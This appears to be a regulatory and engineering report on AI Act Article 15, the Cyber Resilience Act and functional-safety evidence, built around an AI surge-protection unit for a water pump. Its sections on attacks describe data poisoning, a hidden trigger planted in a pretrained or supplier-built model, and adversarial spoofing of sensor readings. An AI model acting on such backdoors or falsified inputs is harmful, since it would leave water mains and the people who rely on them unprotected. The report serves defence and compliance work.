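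A learned model makes an attack harder to recognise. The heating plant in Poland mistook an attack for a contractor's error, and a water company could just as easily mistake one for a false alarm from the model. If the pump unit stops the pump unnecessarily a few times a year, staff will probably blame the model the next time it happens, even if an intruder sent the command. The unit should therefore record its readings, its predictions and who last changed its settings, and send those records to a separate computer. Staff can then restore the unit quickly without erasing the evidence, provided they have kept clean copies of both the model and the controller's program.

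The pressure switch and the relief valve still protect the main if an intruder disables the unit. But in two of the Polish cases, the attackers also disabled protective equipment. The farms had often divided their networks into segments, but the attackers had administrator rights on the gateway and could reach every segment. The relays then accepted a factory password. A modern replacement for the pressure switch may well have a network port for remote readings, and connecting it could expose the switch in the same way.

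## The cybersecurity requirement and the Cyber Resilience Act

If an intruder logs in to the example pump unit with its factory password, the supplier that set the password and the water company that never changed it could each have prevented the attack. EU law gives them separate duties. The supplier's duties come mainly from Article 15 of the AI Act and the Cyber Resilience Act, a 2024 law on the security of hardware and software products, while the water company's come mainly from NIS2, the EU's cybersecurity directive for important organisations.

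### What Article 15 requires

Article 15(1) of the AI Act requires a high-risk AI system to reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently throughout its life. The article's other four paragraphs add some detail and appear in full on the European Commission's *Article 15* page.

*Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2026) points out that the Commission uses "accuracy" to mean the ability to do the job, not the share of correct answers. The difference is large for rare events. A dangerous surge threatens the example main once a year. A unit that checked the main once a minute and never stopped the pump would be right in all but one of its 525,600 checks a year, or 99.9998% of the time, but would fail to protect the main from that surge.

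Under paragraph 3, the supplier must state the unit's accuracy, and the metrics used to measure it, in the instructions for use. Two useful figures would be the share of dangerous surges the unit misses and the number of unnecessary stops a year. Paragraph 2 requires the Commission to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods, but Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues found it uncertain whether anyone is developing them.

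Under paragraph 4, which covers robustness, a system must be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies, both within the system and in its environment. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), by Nolte and colleagues, distinguishes this robustness from resistance to attackers. Such robustness often concerns live data that differ from the training data. For example, if a new housing estate doubles the evening flow, the pump unit might misclassify every evening peak as the start of a surge. Schnitzer, Auer and colleagues (2026), in *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources*, note that the Act's high-risk requirements do not explicitly address such shifts in data.

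Paragraph 1 requires only an appropriate level, so a supplier can reasonably stop when a further measure would barely reduce the danger. Read literally, the phrase "as resilient as possible" would set no limit, because a supplier could always add another sensor.

### Fallback plans and feedback loops

Paragraph 4 also permits, but does not require, backups and fail-safe plans as ways to achieve robustness. The pressure switch and the relief valve are backups in the ordinary sense, but they belong to the water company. A supplier that relies on them should make them a condition of use in the instructions, since other customers may not have them.

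A fail-safe plan for the pump unit is less obvious than it sounds. If its flow sensor fails, an immediate stop can itself send a pressure wave down the main. For a gradual stop, the pressure change is roughly

Δp = 2 × ρ × L × Δv / T

where L is the length of the main and T is the stopping time. If the main is 2 kilometres long and the water moves at one metre per second, an instant stop changes the pressure by about 10 bar, but a stop spread over 40 seconds changes it by only 1 bar. A sensible plan would therefore slow the pump gradually if it has to stop at all.

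The paragraph's last rule covers systems that keep learning after sale. Their providers must reduce the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs, which the Act calls a feedback loop. The pump unit could create such a loop even when it works correctly. If it stops the pump in time, no surge follows, so the record looks the same as for an unnecessary stop. A unit that learned from these records would treat correct stops as false alarms and become slower to act. The supplier could prevent this by using a hydraulic simulation to judge whether each stop was justified.

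Read literally, this rule does not cover a supplier that retrains the model in-house once a year and sends out a new version. The feedback loop would be the same, however, and the supplier would still have to address it under the general robustness duty.

### Attacks on the model

Under paragraph 5, the system must resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter its use, outputs or performance. This includes ordinary break-ins, such as a login with a stolen password. Where appropriate, the supplier must also protect the system against several attacks specific to AI.

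In data poisoning, the attacker manipulates the training data. Suppose the supplier trains the model on 400 recorded surges, and someone with access to the database finds the 40 that began when one type of valve closed and relabels them as harmless. The model learns to classify surges that begin this way as harmless. The supplier may not notice, because test records from the same database carry the same false labels, so the model appears to get them right. Testing the model on separate surges produced on a test rig would reveal the problem.

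Model poisoning targets a component that someone else has already trained. A supplier might adapt a published model for sensor data to water mains. If an attacker had tampered with the published version, three brief dips in flow, exactly one second apart, might make the adapted model report normal operation. Normal test data would almost never contain that pattern. A digital signature on the download proves who published the model, but not that the publisher's copy had not been tampered with.

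Adversarial inputs change the data that the finished model receives. Suppose the unit stops the pump when it predicts a pressure rise of more than 6 bar. A valve closure is about to slow the water by one metre per second, which would raise the pressure by 10 bar. If an intruder halves the reported change in flow, the unit predicts a rise of only 5 bar and leaves the pump running. The unit could detect this by comparing the flow reading with the power drawn by the pump's motor, unless the intruder controls both readings.

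Confidentiality attacks extract information. An intruder who copies the model can test false readings on the copy until one works, without setting off an alarm at the waterworks. The training records may also show which valve closures cause the worst surges.

The paragraph also lists "model flaws" without defining them. One example would be a unit that treats a missing flow reading as zero. Either an accident or an attacker can trigger this flaw, so fixing it improves both robustness and cybersecurity.

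### How much protection is appropriate

Paragraph 5 requires security measures that suit the circumstances and the risks. A recital adds that providers should consider the underlying IT infrastructure where appropriate. A unit that will be connected to a mobile network therefore needs stronger protection than one with no outside connection.

The Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, and Article 9 requires providers to assess risks and reduce them to an acceptable level. Providers therefore need stronger security where the danger to people is greater. An intruder who disables a pump unit on a main that only carries cooling water for machinery may cause an expensive flood, but the same intrusion on a drinking-water main beside a leaking sewer could make thousands of people ill.

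The Act does not explain how to combine probability and severity. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (Gasiola, Cen and Zufall, 2026) shows that the choice of method can change the result. For example, sharing the maintenance password from the previous section among 50 waterworks does not change the average number exposed each year, but all 50 are exposed together. Multiplying probability by severity therefore gives the same risk as for separate passwords. Gasiola and colleagues argue that the Act implies a "severity-first" approach, which would rate the shared password as worse. This approach is better for infrastructure, because a region can send repair crews and bottled water to one town much more easily than to 50.

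Probability is also hard to estimate when the cause is an attacker. A supplier relying on past incidents would have rated attacks on small waterworks as much less likely in June 2026 than in August, after the American wave of attacks. Gasiola and colleagues warn of "risk hacking", in which providers choose methods that make their systems look less risky and so avoid the high-risk class. A provider has a similar incentive to understate risk when it decides how much security to pay for.

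### Can anyone check a duty without numbers?

Article 15 sets no maximum for missed surges and no minimum for resistance to attack. Schnitzer and colleagues, who work at Siemens and the Technical University of Munich, divided the Act's high-risk articles into 87 requirements. They judged that only 27 directly address risks specific to AI, including six of the eight in Article 15. They also found that Article 15 names particular attacks but describes accuracy and robustness only in abstract terms. The four people who classified the requirements had similar backgrounds and agreed least about which ones were specific to AI, so the exact count matters less than the general pattern.

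Vague wording is normal in EU product law, which leaves technical detail to standards. Lawmakers also had a good reason to avoid a single figure, because Article 15 covers both pump units and software that ranks job applicants. But the standards may not supply figures either. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues expect the standard on accuracy and robustness to describe how to choose and measure metrics, while leaving providers, and ultimately enforcement authorities, to decide what error rates are acceptable.

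Some checks are still possible. The *Article 15* checklist from Fraunhofer FOKUS, a German research institute, includes yes-or-no items such as whether the provider has completed and recorded robustness tests. An inspector can answer these in an afternoon, but a supplier could tick every box even if its unit failed half the tests.

The accuracy figures in the instructions are more useful, because the supplier has to commit itself to a number, which makes the duty partly checkable. If the supplier of the pump unit declares that it misses 2% of dangerous surges and an authority's tests find 10%, the authority can challenge the declared figure without deciding what "appropriate" means. A supplier that overstated the miss rate to protect itself would put off customers and invite the objection that the unit is not accurate enough.

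Paragraph 3 requires no such number for cybersecurity. A standard could fill this gap by prescribing how suppliers report their tests, without setting a pass mark. For instance, the supplier might have to state how many surges the unit still caught when an attacker could alter the readings from one of its four sensors by up to 10%. Water companies could then compare products, and an authority could repeat the test.

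### When the Cyber Resilience Act is enough

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/2847, applies to products that contain software or connect to other devices, whether or not they use AI. Manufacturers must assess cybersecurity risks and sell products with secure default settings, protection against unauthorised access and no known exploitable vulnerabilities. They must also fix new vulnerabilities during a support period of at least five years, or longer if customers can expect to use the product for longer, as is usual with industrial equipment.

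Article 12 of that law connects it to the AI Act. A high-risk AI system counts as meeting the cybersecurity part of Article 15 under three conditions:

- The product meets the Cyber Resilience Act's essential security requirements.
- The manufacturer's procedures for handling vulnerabilities meet them too.
- The manufacturer's EU declaration of conformity demonstrates the level of protection that Article 15 requires.

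Under the third condition, the supplier of the pump unit still has to deal with poisoned data and adversarial inputs, which recital 51 of the Cyber Resilience Act lists among the risks to assess. The supplier does not, however, need a second set of evidence. The declaration is a short form with the product's name, the manufacturer's address and the standards applied, so in practice the proof will have to be in the technical documentation behind it. The rule also does not cover accuracy or robustness, so a pump unit could comply with it fully and still miss half of all surges.

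The 2026 amendments repeat the rule in a new Article 42(3) of the AI Act. According to the recitals, this only makes the link between the two laws more visible and does not change it. The new paragraph is still useful to a supplier that reads only the AI Act.

Two of the Cyber Resilience Act's requirements are awkward for learned models. One is the ban on known exploitable vulnerabilities, because researchers have shown that adversarial inputs can fool many kinds of neural network. However, a vulnerability is exploitable under the Act only if an adversary could use it effectively "under practical operational conditions". A supplier can therefore argue that a weakness is not exploitable if the attacker would need to falsify several authenticated sensors at once, but not if compromising one unprotected mobile link would be enough.

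The other requirement is to provide security updates separately from new functions where technically feasible, as it often is for ordinary software. But when a supplier retrains the model to resist a new attack, it may also change how the unit reacts to genuine surges. The water company should therefore test such an update before installing it, even though security updates are normally urgent.

The Cyber Resilience Act covers only products that companies supply commercially, so this route is unavailable for some AI systems. A water company that builds a pump unit for its own use, for example, would have to show compliance with Article 15 directly.

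### Which assessment applies, and from when

For a high-risk system that uses the Cyber Resilience Act route, the AI Act's assessment procedure normally covers cybersecurity as well. For infrastructure AI, that means the supplier assesses itself. The exception is products on the Cyber Resilience Act's list of "important" products, which must still go through that law's stricter cybersecurity checks.

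| High-risk AI system | Category in the Cyber Resilience Act | Who assesses its cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|
| Example pump unit | Not listed | The supplier |
| Controller whose core function is managing a telecoms network | Important, class I | The supplier if it fully applies the recognised standards, otherwise an outside body |
| Intrusion detector | Important, class II | An outside body |

A product's core function decides its category. The pump unit may contain a modem and an operating system, both of which are on the list, but this does not make the unit an important product.

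Oddly, an outside body must therefore examine a program that watches for intruders, but not a program that can stop the water supply. The intrusion detector is treated more strictly because many other products depend on it for their security. That is a fair reason, but it does little to justify letting the supplier of the pump unit judge its own defences.

The AI Act's duties for infrastructure begin on 2 December 2027, nine days before the main duties of the Cyber Resilience Act, which begin on 11 December 2027. The European Commission's *Commission publishes new guidance to support timely Cyber Resilience Act implementation* confirmed the later date in July 2026. A supplier that launches a new pump unit between the two dates may not yet be able to issue the declaration that Article 12 requires, so it should be ready to prove compliance with Article 15 directly.

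The two laws differ more in their transitional rules than in their dates. Under the AI Act, a supplier that has sold one unit of a model before the deadline may keep selling that model unchanged. The Cyber Resilience Act exempts only products already on the market before 11 December 2027, and EU product law generally applies that test to each unit. A pump unit of an old model sold in 2029 could therefore be exempt from Article 15 of the AI Act but would still need secure default settings and a support period under the Cyber Resilience Act. Those requirements are more valuable than Article 15 to a buyer worried about factory passwords.

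### The operator's duties

A secure product can still be installed on an insecure network. NIS2, Directive (EU) 2022/2555, requires organisations in important sectors to manage their own cybersecurity risks, including through access control, backups, staff training and supplier security. Management must approve and oversee the measures. A company that its government has identified as a critical entity, such as the example water company, automatically counts as an "essential" entity, the directive's stricter category.

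The EU network code on cybersecurity, Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1366, also applies to electricity. It classifies companies by how badly a cyberattack on them could disrupt electricity flows between countries. "High-impact" companies must apply minimum security controls, and "critical-impact" companies must apply advanced ones. The code would matter for an AI stability detector at a national grid operator, but it does not apply to the pump unit. Because the code assesses companies individually, it may miss a weakness that many small sites share, like the one at the 30 Polish wind and solar farms.

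Neither law states how strong an attacker the operator must be able to resist. Engineers often use IEC 62443, a series of international standards for industrial control systems, which defines four security levels by the attacker's ability:

- Level 1 protects against accidental or casual misuse.
- Level 2 protects against deliberate attacks with simple means and general skills.
- Level 3 protects against sophisticated attacks by people who know control systems.
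- Level 4 protects against similar attackers with extensive resources and strong motivation.

Someone who tries default passwords on controllers that are visible from the internet is a level 2 attacker. The group that damaged equipment from several manufacturers in Poland was at level 3 or above.

The standards also distinguish the level a product can support from the level the installed system achieves. The pump unit might support level 3, but the installation may not even achieve level 2 if the water company keeps the factory password and connects the unit to a mobile network where any subscriber's device can reach it. The levels give buyers and suppliers a number to put in a contract, which Article 15 does not. But the standards were written for ordinary control equipment, so a high level is little evidence that a model can recognise plausible but false readings.

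For the example pump unit, the work divides as follows.

| Task | Who does it | Source of the duty | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protect the model against poisoning and adversarial inputs, and declare its accuracy | Supplier | AI Act, Article 15 | 2 December 2027 |
| Provide secure default settings, access control and security updates | Supplier | Cyber Resilience Act | 11 December 2027 |
| Follow the instructions and assign trained people to oversee the unit | Water company | AI Act, Article 26 | 2 December 2027 |
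| Separate networks, control logins and check suppliers | Water company | NIS2 | Already, through national law |
| Agree on a security level and test whether the installation achieves it | Both | IEC 62443, if the contract includes it | The date in the contract |

It can be unclear whether the supplier or the water company is responsible for some tasks. For example, the supplier can build in a check that sensor readings are authentic, but the check will not work if the water company's old flow meter cannot sign its data. The purchase contract should specify who replaces the meter.

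### Standards and plans in progress

Two planned European standards would add detail to Article 15's requirements. prEN 18229-2 covers accuracy and robustness, and prEN 18282 covers cybersecurity. Both were still in development in October 2026.

The 2026 amendments also require the Commission to request standards that help companies comply with the AI Act and other product laws together. This requirement covers only the laws listed in Annex I of the AI Act, which does not include the Cyber Resilience Act. Article 12 of the Cyber Resilience Act already links the two laws, and a common standard would spare suppliers a lot of guesswork.

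The Commission has also proposed revising the Cybersecurity Act, the law behind the EU's cybersecurity agency and its certification schemes. The revision would let the EU designate high-risk suppliers in technology supply chains. Eurelectric, which represents the electricity industry, supports the revision in its *Response to EU Cybersecurity Act II* (2026) but asks that buyers be allowed to show that technical measures can control the risk from such suppliers. It also wants longer transition periods and financial help, because grid equipment stays in use for decades.

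Eurelectric's argument works well for equipment that an operator can isolate from its maker, but it is weaker for learned models. A hostile supplier could train a hidden trigger into the pump unit before delivery, and the water company would have little chance of finding it. Article 15 offers little help because it requires resistance to "unauthorised third parties", and the supplier isn't one. It is therefore legitimate to be concerned about who built a safety component that contains a learned model, even if the component passes every technical test.

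On 7 July, Euronews' *Brussels pitches AI cybersecurity plan amid dependence on US models* (2026) reported on the Commission's action plan on cybersecurity and AI, which deals mainly with AI as a tool for attackers and defenders. According to Telecompaper's *EU rolls out AI cybersecurity action plan*, the plan addresses the use of AI to automate attacks and find vulnerabilities, promotes AI that prevents them, and builds on existing laws, including the AI Act and the Cyber Resilience Act. Uuk reports that the AI Office, the Commission's AI department, updated the AI Act's Advisory Forum on the plan in November. An action plan is not binding, so it adds no duties for the supplier of the pump unit. Its subject still matters to water companies because attackers have already used commercial AI models against the utility in Monterrey.

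### An intrusion detector that can isolate equipment

Suppose the water company buys an AI intrusion detector that can disconnect any device it flags as compromised. Recital 55 excludes components intended solely for cybersecurity, and the supplier advertises the detector only for that purpose. Whether the exclusion should apply depends on which devices the detector can disconnect.

If the AI security tool can only cut the supplier's maintenance link, the pumps keep running and a mistake endangers nobody. If it can cut the link that carries a hilltop tank's level readings, a false alarm can leave the town without water, as a mobile network failure would. If it can disconnect the pump unit from its flow sensor, it can disable a safety component.

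False alarms are likely to cause most of this harm. If a real intrusion happens once in ten years and the detector isolates equipment by mistake twice a year, 20 of every 21 isolations affect a plant that is not under attack. A detector that can isolate equipment does more than serve cybersecurity. If its failure would endanger health, it should count as a safety component under Article 6(1b), which has no exception for cybersecurity tools.

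The best objection to the high-risk duties is that operators might respond by switching off automatic isolation. The attackers in the Polish heating plant had a week to explore its network, and a detector that cut them off on the first day could have kept the turbine running. But the duties would still allow automatic isolation. They would require the supplier to measure how often it happens by mistake, which a water company would want to know anyway.

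Because the product is an intrusion detector, it needs an outside security assessment under the Cyber Resilience Act, whether or not it is high-risk under the AI Act. That assessment would show whether an intruder can disable the detector, but it need not cover how often the detector wrongly isolates a pump. If the product were high-risk, the accuracy and robustness requirements in Article 15 of the AI Act would cover those errors.

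A supplier can avoid most of the difficulty by letting the detector cut only remote access and leaving local control and protection connected. A false alarm would then temporarily stop the control room from monitoring the station, but the pump, the pressure switch and the relief valve would keep working.

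## Showing that a learned safety function is reliable enough

The example pump unit can miss a surge even if no intruder reaches it. Article 15 of the AI Act requires the supplier to declare how accurate the unit is, but sets no minimum. Functional safety gives engineers a way to choose a reliability target and, for switches and relays, established ways to show that a device meets it. Choosing a target for a learned model is fairly easy, but showing that the model meets it is much harder.

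### Demands and safety integrity levels

The hazard on the example main is a pressure surge strong enough to burst the pipe. Engineers call each occasion when the protection has to act a demand, and the chance that it doesn't act is its probability of failure on demand. If every surge that gets past the protection bursts the pipe, then

bursts per year = demands per year × probability of failure on demand

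The example main faces one demand a year. If the water company accepts one burst in 1,000 years, the main's protection as a whole can be allowed to fail on at most 1 demand in 1,000.

IEC 61508, the main international standard on functional safety, sorts safety functions into four safety integrity levels (SILs). These are the bands for functions that have to act no more than once a year:

| Level | Probability of failure on demand | Bursts on the example main with no other protection |
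|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | One in 10 to 100 years |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | One in 100 to 1,000 years |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | One in 1,000 to 10,000 years |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | One in 10,000 to 100,000 years |

For functions used more frequently or continuously, the standard limits the rate of dangerous failures per hour. An AI speed controller that adjusts the pump every few seconds would have to average less than one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours (about 11 years) to reach even SIL 1.

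Engineers can estimate the figure for the pressure switch from its parts. Suppose the switch develops a dangerous fault once in 50 years on average, and a technician tests it every year. A fault then stays hidden for six months on average, so the switch is out of action about 1% of the time and fails on about 1 demand in 100. Testing it every six months would halve both figures.

This method doesn't work for a learned model, because the model does not wear out. It misses particular surges, usually ones unlike its training data, and it would miss the same ones again. A yearly test with an easy surge would reveal a broken sensor but not the surges the model misses.

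Ordinary software has the same kind of fault, which engineers call systematic. IEC 61508 therefore prescribes methods for specifying, writing and checking programs, with stricter methods at higher safety integrity levels. *Artificial intelligence in the context of functional safety*, from KAN, the German commission that represents occupational safety interests in standardisation, finds no usable information on AI in the standard.

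*On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence* (2020) notes that engineers can still set a SIL for an AI system, because the hazard analysis treats any control system as a black box. Only the rules for assessing the system may have to change. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) argues that a fixed list of methods for each level can hardly work for machine learning. It proposes assurance cases, which are structured arguments that the measures chosen for a particular system are sufficient. Assurance cases suit unusual systems better than checklists do, but a well-written one can still rest on weak evidence. For the pump unit, the most important evidence is how many surges it has caught.

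### How many surges the unit has to catch

If the unit misses a surge with probability p, it catches n independent surges in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To show with 95% confidence that p is below some limit, the supplier needs enough failure-free tests that a unit exactly at the limit would pass them all no more than 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

A limit of 1 in 100 requires 299 failure-free demands, and a limit of 1 in 1,000 requires 2,995, so every tenfold improvement needs about ten times as many. At one demand a year, the example main would take 299 years to reach the first total and 2,995 years to reach the second. SIL 1 requires 29 failure-free demands and SIL 4 requires 29,956.

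A unit that only just meets the target will almost certainly fail this test. A unit that misses 1 surge in 200, half the 1-in-100 limit, has only a 22% chance of catching all 299. Even one that misses 1 in 1,000 passes only 74% of the time. A supplier can allow for one miss by running 473 tests instead of 299, but it has to decide this beforehand. If it keeps adding tests after each miss until the results meet the target, the 95% confidence level no longer holds.

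### Test rigs and simulation

Testing can avoid the 299-year wait. A test rig that produces a surge every ten minutes needs just over two days for 299 surges and about three weeks for 2,995. A hydraulic simulation might need only an afternoon. It is harder to show that these surges are like the ones on a real main.

Suppose 2% of real surges involve trapped air, which changes how the pressure builds up, and the simulation leaves air out. If the unit misses all of these surges, it fails on at least 1 demand in 50, even if it has caught a million simulated surges. Simulating 2,995 surges that differ only slightly in starting pressure also adds little, because the evidence is closer to that from one test than from 2,995 independent tests.

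The ISO/IEC technical report *Functional safety and AI systems* (TR 5469, 2024) gives the most detailed guidance on this. It recommends deriving the size of a test from the target failure rate and the required confidence, as in the calculation above, and building the test data from the hazard analysis. For the pump unit, the engineers would list everything that can cause a surge, such as a valve closing suddenly or a power cut stopping the pump. They would then vary the flow, temperature and sensor noise for each cause, and check that small changes in the readings don't change the unit's decision.

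ISO and IEC also recommend repeating some simulated cases physically to check the simulation. Simulation lets engineers make a sensor fail halfway through a surge or try pressures that would wreck a real main. But neither a rig nor a simulation covers causes that nobody has thought of, which turn up only in use.

### Records from other waterworks

If the supplier has installed the unit at 50 waterworks, each with one dangerous surge a year, it can collect 299 demands in six years. Collecting 2,995 would take 60 years, which is longer than the equipment is likely to last.

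A combined figure can also hide one very badly protected main. Suppose the unit works perfectly at 49 waterworks but misses half the surges at the fiftieth, which has an unusual valve. The average is still only 1 miss in 100 demands. The supplier should therefore report results by type of installation, though each group then has less data.

Retraining causes a bigger problem because the new version can behave differently on any input, so the supplier cannot simply count the old version's successes towards the new version's record. ISO and IEC explain that engineers usually design safety measures so that they can test each one separately, whereas training data added to reduce one risk can affect how a model handles others. For example, a version that learns to recognise the unusual valve may become worse at recognising a power cut.

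If the supplier retrains the unit every year, each version gets only 50 demands across the 50 waterworks. Even if a version catches all 50, the supplier can say with 95% confidence only that it misses fewer than about 1 in 17. With yearly retraining, the field evidence therefore never supports more than SIL 1. The supplier should also replay old surges through each new version, but must keep some of them out of the training data.

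The evidence can also stop applying to a model that hasn't changed, because the main can change. If the water company replaces a plastic pipe with a steel one, the pressure wave may travel at 1,000 metres per second instead of 400. By the formula for water hammer, a drop in flow speed of one metre per second then raises the pressure by 10 bar instead of 4. A model trained on data from the plastic pipe would still predict 4 bar and might leave the pump running. Engineers call this concept drift, which means that the correct output for the same readings has changed. The water company should therefore test the unit again whenever it installs a new pipe, valve or sensor.

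### Sharing the work between independent layers

The water company needs its protection to fail on no more than 1 demand in 1,000, but the AI does not have to achieve this alone. Suppose the unit misses 1 surge in 10, the pressure switch fails 1 time in 100, and either device can prevent a burst by itself. If they fail independently, both fail together on

0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001

or 1 demand in 1,000. The supplier then needs 29 failure-free tests instead of 2,995. Engineers in the process industries already work in a similar way. Their standard, IEC 61511, lets a company count on an ordinary control system for at most a tenfold reduction in risk unless the system meets the requirements for safety systems.

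The result depends on independence. Suppose both devices read the same pressure sensor, and it fails on 5 demands in 1,000. The combined probability becomes

0.005 + 0.995 × 0.001 ≈ 0.006

or about 6 in 1,000. The sensor now causes five-sixths of the failures, so the water company would gain far more from a second sensor than from a better model.

Devices can also fail together without sharing any part. Suppose 5% of surges build up very fast. The unit misses all of these and 1 in 19 of the rest, which is still 1 in 10 overall. The switch is too slow for 1 in 10 of the fast surges and fails on 1 in 190 of the others, which is 1 in 100 overall. Both devices then fail on about 5 surges in 1,000, five times as many as multiplying the two averages would give. A water company therefore most needs to know whether the unit misses the same surges as the switch, and a supplier that gives only an average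 miss rate leaves this out.

The relief valve helps in all these cases because it needs no sensor or electricity. If it fails to open 1 time in 100, independently of the other two devices, the risk falls by another factor of 100. But a fast surge could defeat all three, so engineers should check that the valve can open in time.

An AI layer can also add demands. Suppose the unit reduces the surges that reach the switch from 1 a year to 0.1, but each unnecessary stop has a 10% chance of causing a dangerous surge. Two unnecessary stops a year would add 0.2 surges, for a total of 0.3, which is still fewer than without the unit. At nine unnecessary stops a year, the unit would cause as many surges as it prevents.

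### Limits, fallbacks and advice

Designers can prevent most of this harm with a hard limit on the AI's output. A small conventional program between the model and the motor could enforce the 40-second stop calculated earlier for a 2-kilometre main, whatever the model outputs, and engineers can check that program line by line.

The same limit also slows down necessary stops. Reducing the minimum from 40 seconds to 10 would make the unit more useful in an emergency but allow a pressure change of about 4 bar instead of 1. ISO and IEC warn that if the limits are too tight, the AI ends up behaving like the limiter and the company gains nothing from it. Before choosing the limit, engineers therefore have to decide how much pressure change the pipe can tolerate.

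Another design hands control to a simpler system when the AI seems unreliable. A monitor might check whether the readings are outside the range of the training data, whether a sensor has frozen, or whether the model is responding too slowly. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the American cybersecurity agency CISA wrote with agencies from six other countries, advises operators to set thresholds for returning to non-AI systems. The handover must come early enough for the simpler system to reach a safe state. In a water main, this takes time because the moving water has momentum.

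*Taming Silent Failures* (2025) develops this idea for cars. It pairs an AI component that is hard to verify with a simpler monitor that engineers can verify mathematically, and a mechanism that brings the car to a safe state. In its example, the AI's function has level D, the strictest of the car industry's four safety levels, while the monitor meets level B. Level B may be too low for the monitor. The car standard ISO 26262 lets designers meet a level D requirement with two independent parts rated B, but an AI component that cannot earn a rating does not count as one of them.

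A monitor for the pump unit would also have difficulty detecting the unit's most dangerous failure, a missed surge, because the unit's output is then the same as when there is no surge. To detect this failure, the monitor would have to detect surges itself, which would make it another protective layer, much like the pressure switch. Monitors are best at catching broken inputs and impossible outputs.

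Companies can also limit the AI to giving advice. *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence* suggests that an assistance system normally needs no SIL if a person can always override it. That is reasonable for a model that reports a sticking relief valve, since a technician has days to check the valve. But a pressure wave crosses the 2-kilometre main in two seconds, so an operator could not respond to a surge warning in time, and being able to override the AI would help little.

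Human intervention can make things worse. ISO and IEC give the example of a driver who doesn't notice black ice, doesn't understand why the automated car is going so slowly, and takes over. CISA recommends training staff to check an AI's output against other evidence, such as a separate sensor or the sound of a machine. Staff who see only the AI's explanation would find it hard to know when to intervene.

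### Proving how a small network behaves

Tests check individual cases, whereas formal verification can prove that a network behaves correctly for every input in a given range. Suppose a tiny network predicts the pressure rise y, in bar, from a drop in flow speed x, in metres per second:

y = 10 × max(0, x) − 10 × max(0, x − 1)

Each "max" is one unit of the network, which passes on positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. The pump stops if y is above 6. The supplier wants to prove that the pump stops for every drop between 0.8 and 2 metres per second.

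A quick method finds the range of each unit separately. The first lies between 0.8 and 2, and the second between 0 and 1. The lowest prediction these ranges allow is 10 × 0.8 − 10 × 1 = −2, which proves nothing. This bound is too low because it combines the first unit's lowest value with the second's highest, and no single drop in flow produces both.

An exact method splits the range at the point where the second unit switches on. Between 0.8 and 1, that unit outputs zero and y lies between 8 and 10. Between 1 and 2, the two terms partly cancel and y is exactly 10. The pump therefore stops for every value in the range, including the infinitely many that nobody has tested.

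The number of cases can double with every unit. Twenty units can produce about a million cases, and 300 units more than 10⁹⁰. Verification software can rule out most cases without examining them, but in 2024 ISO and IEC still described scaling such guarantees to large and varied networks as a challenge. A supplier whose product reads four sensors may not need a large network, and has a good reason to prefer a small one because it may be able to prove something about how that network behaves.

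A bigger difficulty is knowing what to prove. The proof above assumes that every dangerous surge begins with a drop in flow of at least 0.8 metres per second and that the flow sensor reports it correctly. If engineers could describe all dangerous surges this precisely, they could write the rule directly, without a learned model. Proofs are therefore most useful for partial guarantees, for example that the unit always stops the pump in the clearest cases, or that sensor noise of 1% never changes its decision.

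### The ISO/IEC classes and their successor

ISO and IEC combine these considerations in a two-part classification. One part, the technology class, describes how well engineers can check the AI. Class I covers AI that existing functional safety standards can handle. Class II covers AI that also needs extra methods, and Class III covers AI for which no adequate methods were known when their report appeared. Deep learning models are likely to be in Class II or III, although the ordinary code that runs them can be in Class I.

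The usage level describes what the AI does.

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example on the main |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Can make automatic decisions within a safety function | The pump unit, if the water company relies on it to reach its target |
| A2 | Works within a safety system but makes no automatic decisions for it | A model that diagnoses faults in the pressure switch |
| B1 and B2 | Helps engineers develop the safety system | A tool that suggests settings for the switch |
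| C | Is outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly, or provides extra protection that the company doesn't rely on | The pump unit, if the switch and the valve reach the target alone |
| D | Cannot affect the safety function | A demand forecast on a separate computer |

The classification permits learning during operation only at level D. At the other levels, training has to finish before the AI goes into service.

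The pump unit's place in the table depends on the equipment around it. If the switch and the valve each fail 1 time in 100, independently, they fail together on 1 demand in 10,000, which meets the target without the AI and puts the unit at level C. If the water company later removes the valve to save on maintenance, the same unit moves to A1 and needs much stronger evidence. But under the AI Act, the unit is a safety component in both cases because its purpose is protective.

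The technology classes are less helpful because a supplier has to solve most of the problem before it knows its model's class. A model belongs in Class II if engineers can find methods that reduce the risk enough, and in Class III if they can't. The document is also a technical report, so it contains no binding requirements.

Its successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, should contain some. A joint group of AI and functional safety experts is developing it, according to BSI, the British standards body. DIN, its German counterpart, lists Part 1 as requirements for use alongside existing functional safety standards. Part 2 gives guidance and Part 3 gives examples. The comment period on the draft of Part 3 closed on 11 April 2026, according to the Serbian standards institute, and there is no sign that ISO and IEC have published that part since. Even once published, TS 22440 will not be an EU harmonised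 standard, so following it will not create a presumption that a product meets the AI Act.

The car industry is further ahead with ISO/PAS 8800, a specification for AI in road vehicles. In August, TÜV Rheinland (2026) completed its first certification under it, for the Chinese carmaker Dongfeng. The certificate covers the management processes of the carmaker's development centre. Good processes make mistakes less likely, but a water company that bought a pump unit based on such a certificate would still not know how many surges the unit misses.

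### Language models in safety decisions

In voluntary guidance, CISA and its partners say that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology. They are concerned that these models can invent plausible but false information. They expect companies to use conventional predictive models near the equipment and language models mainly in business systems, perhaps on data exported from the plant.

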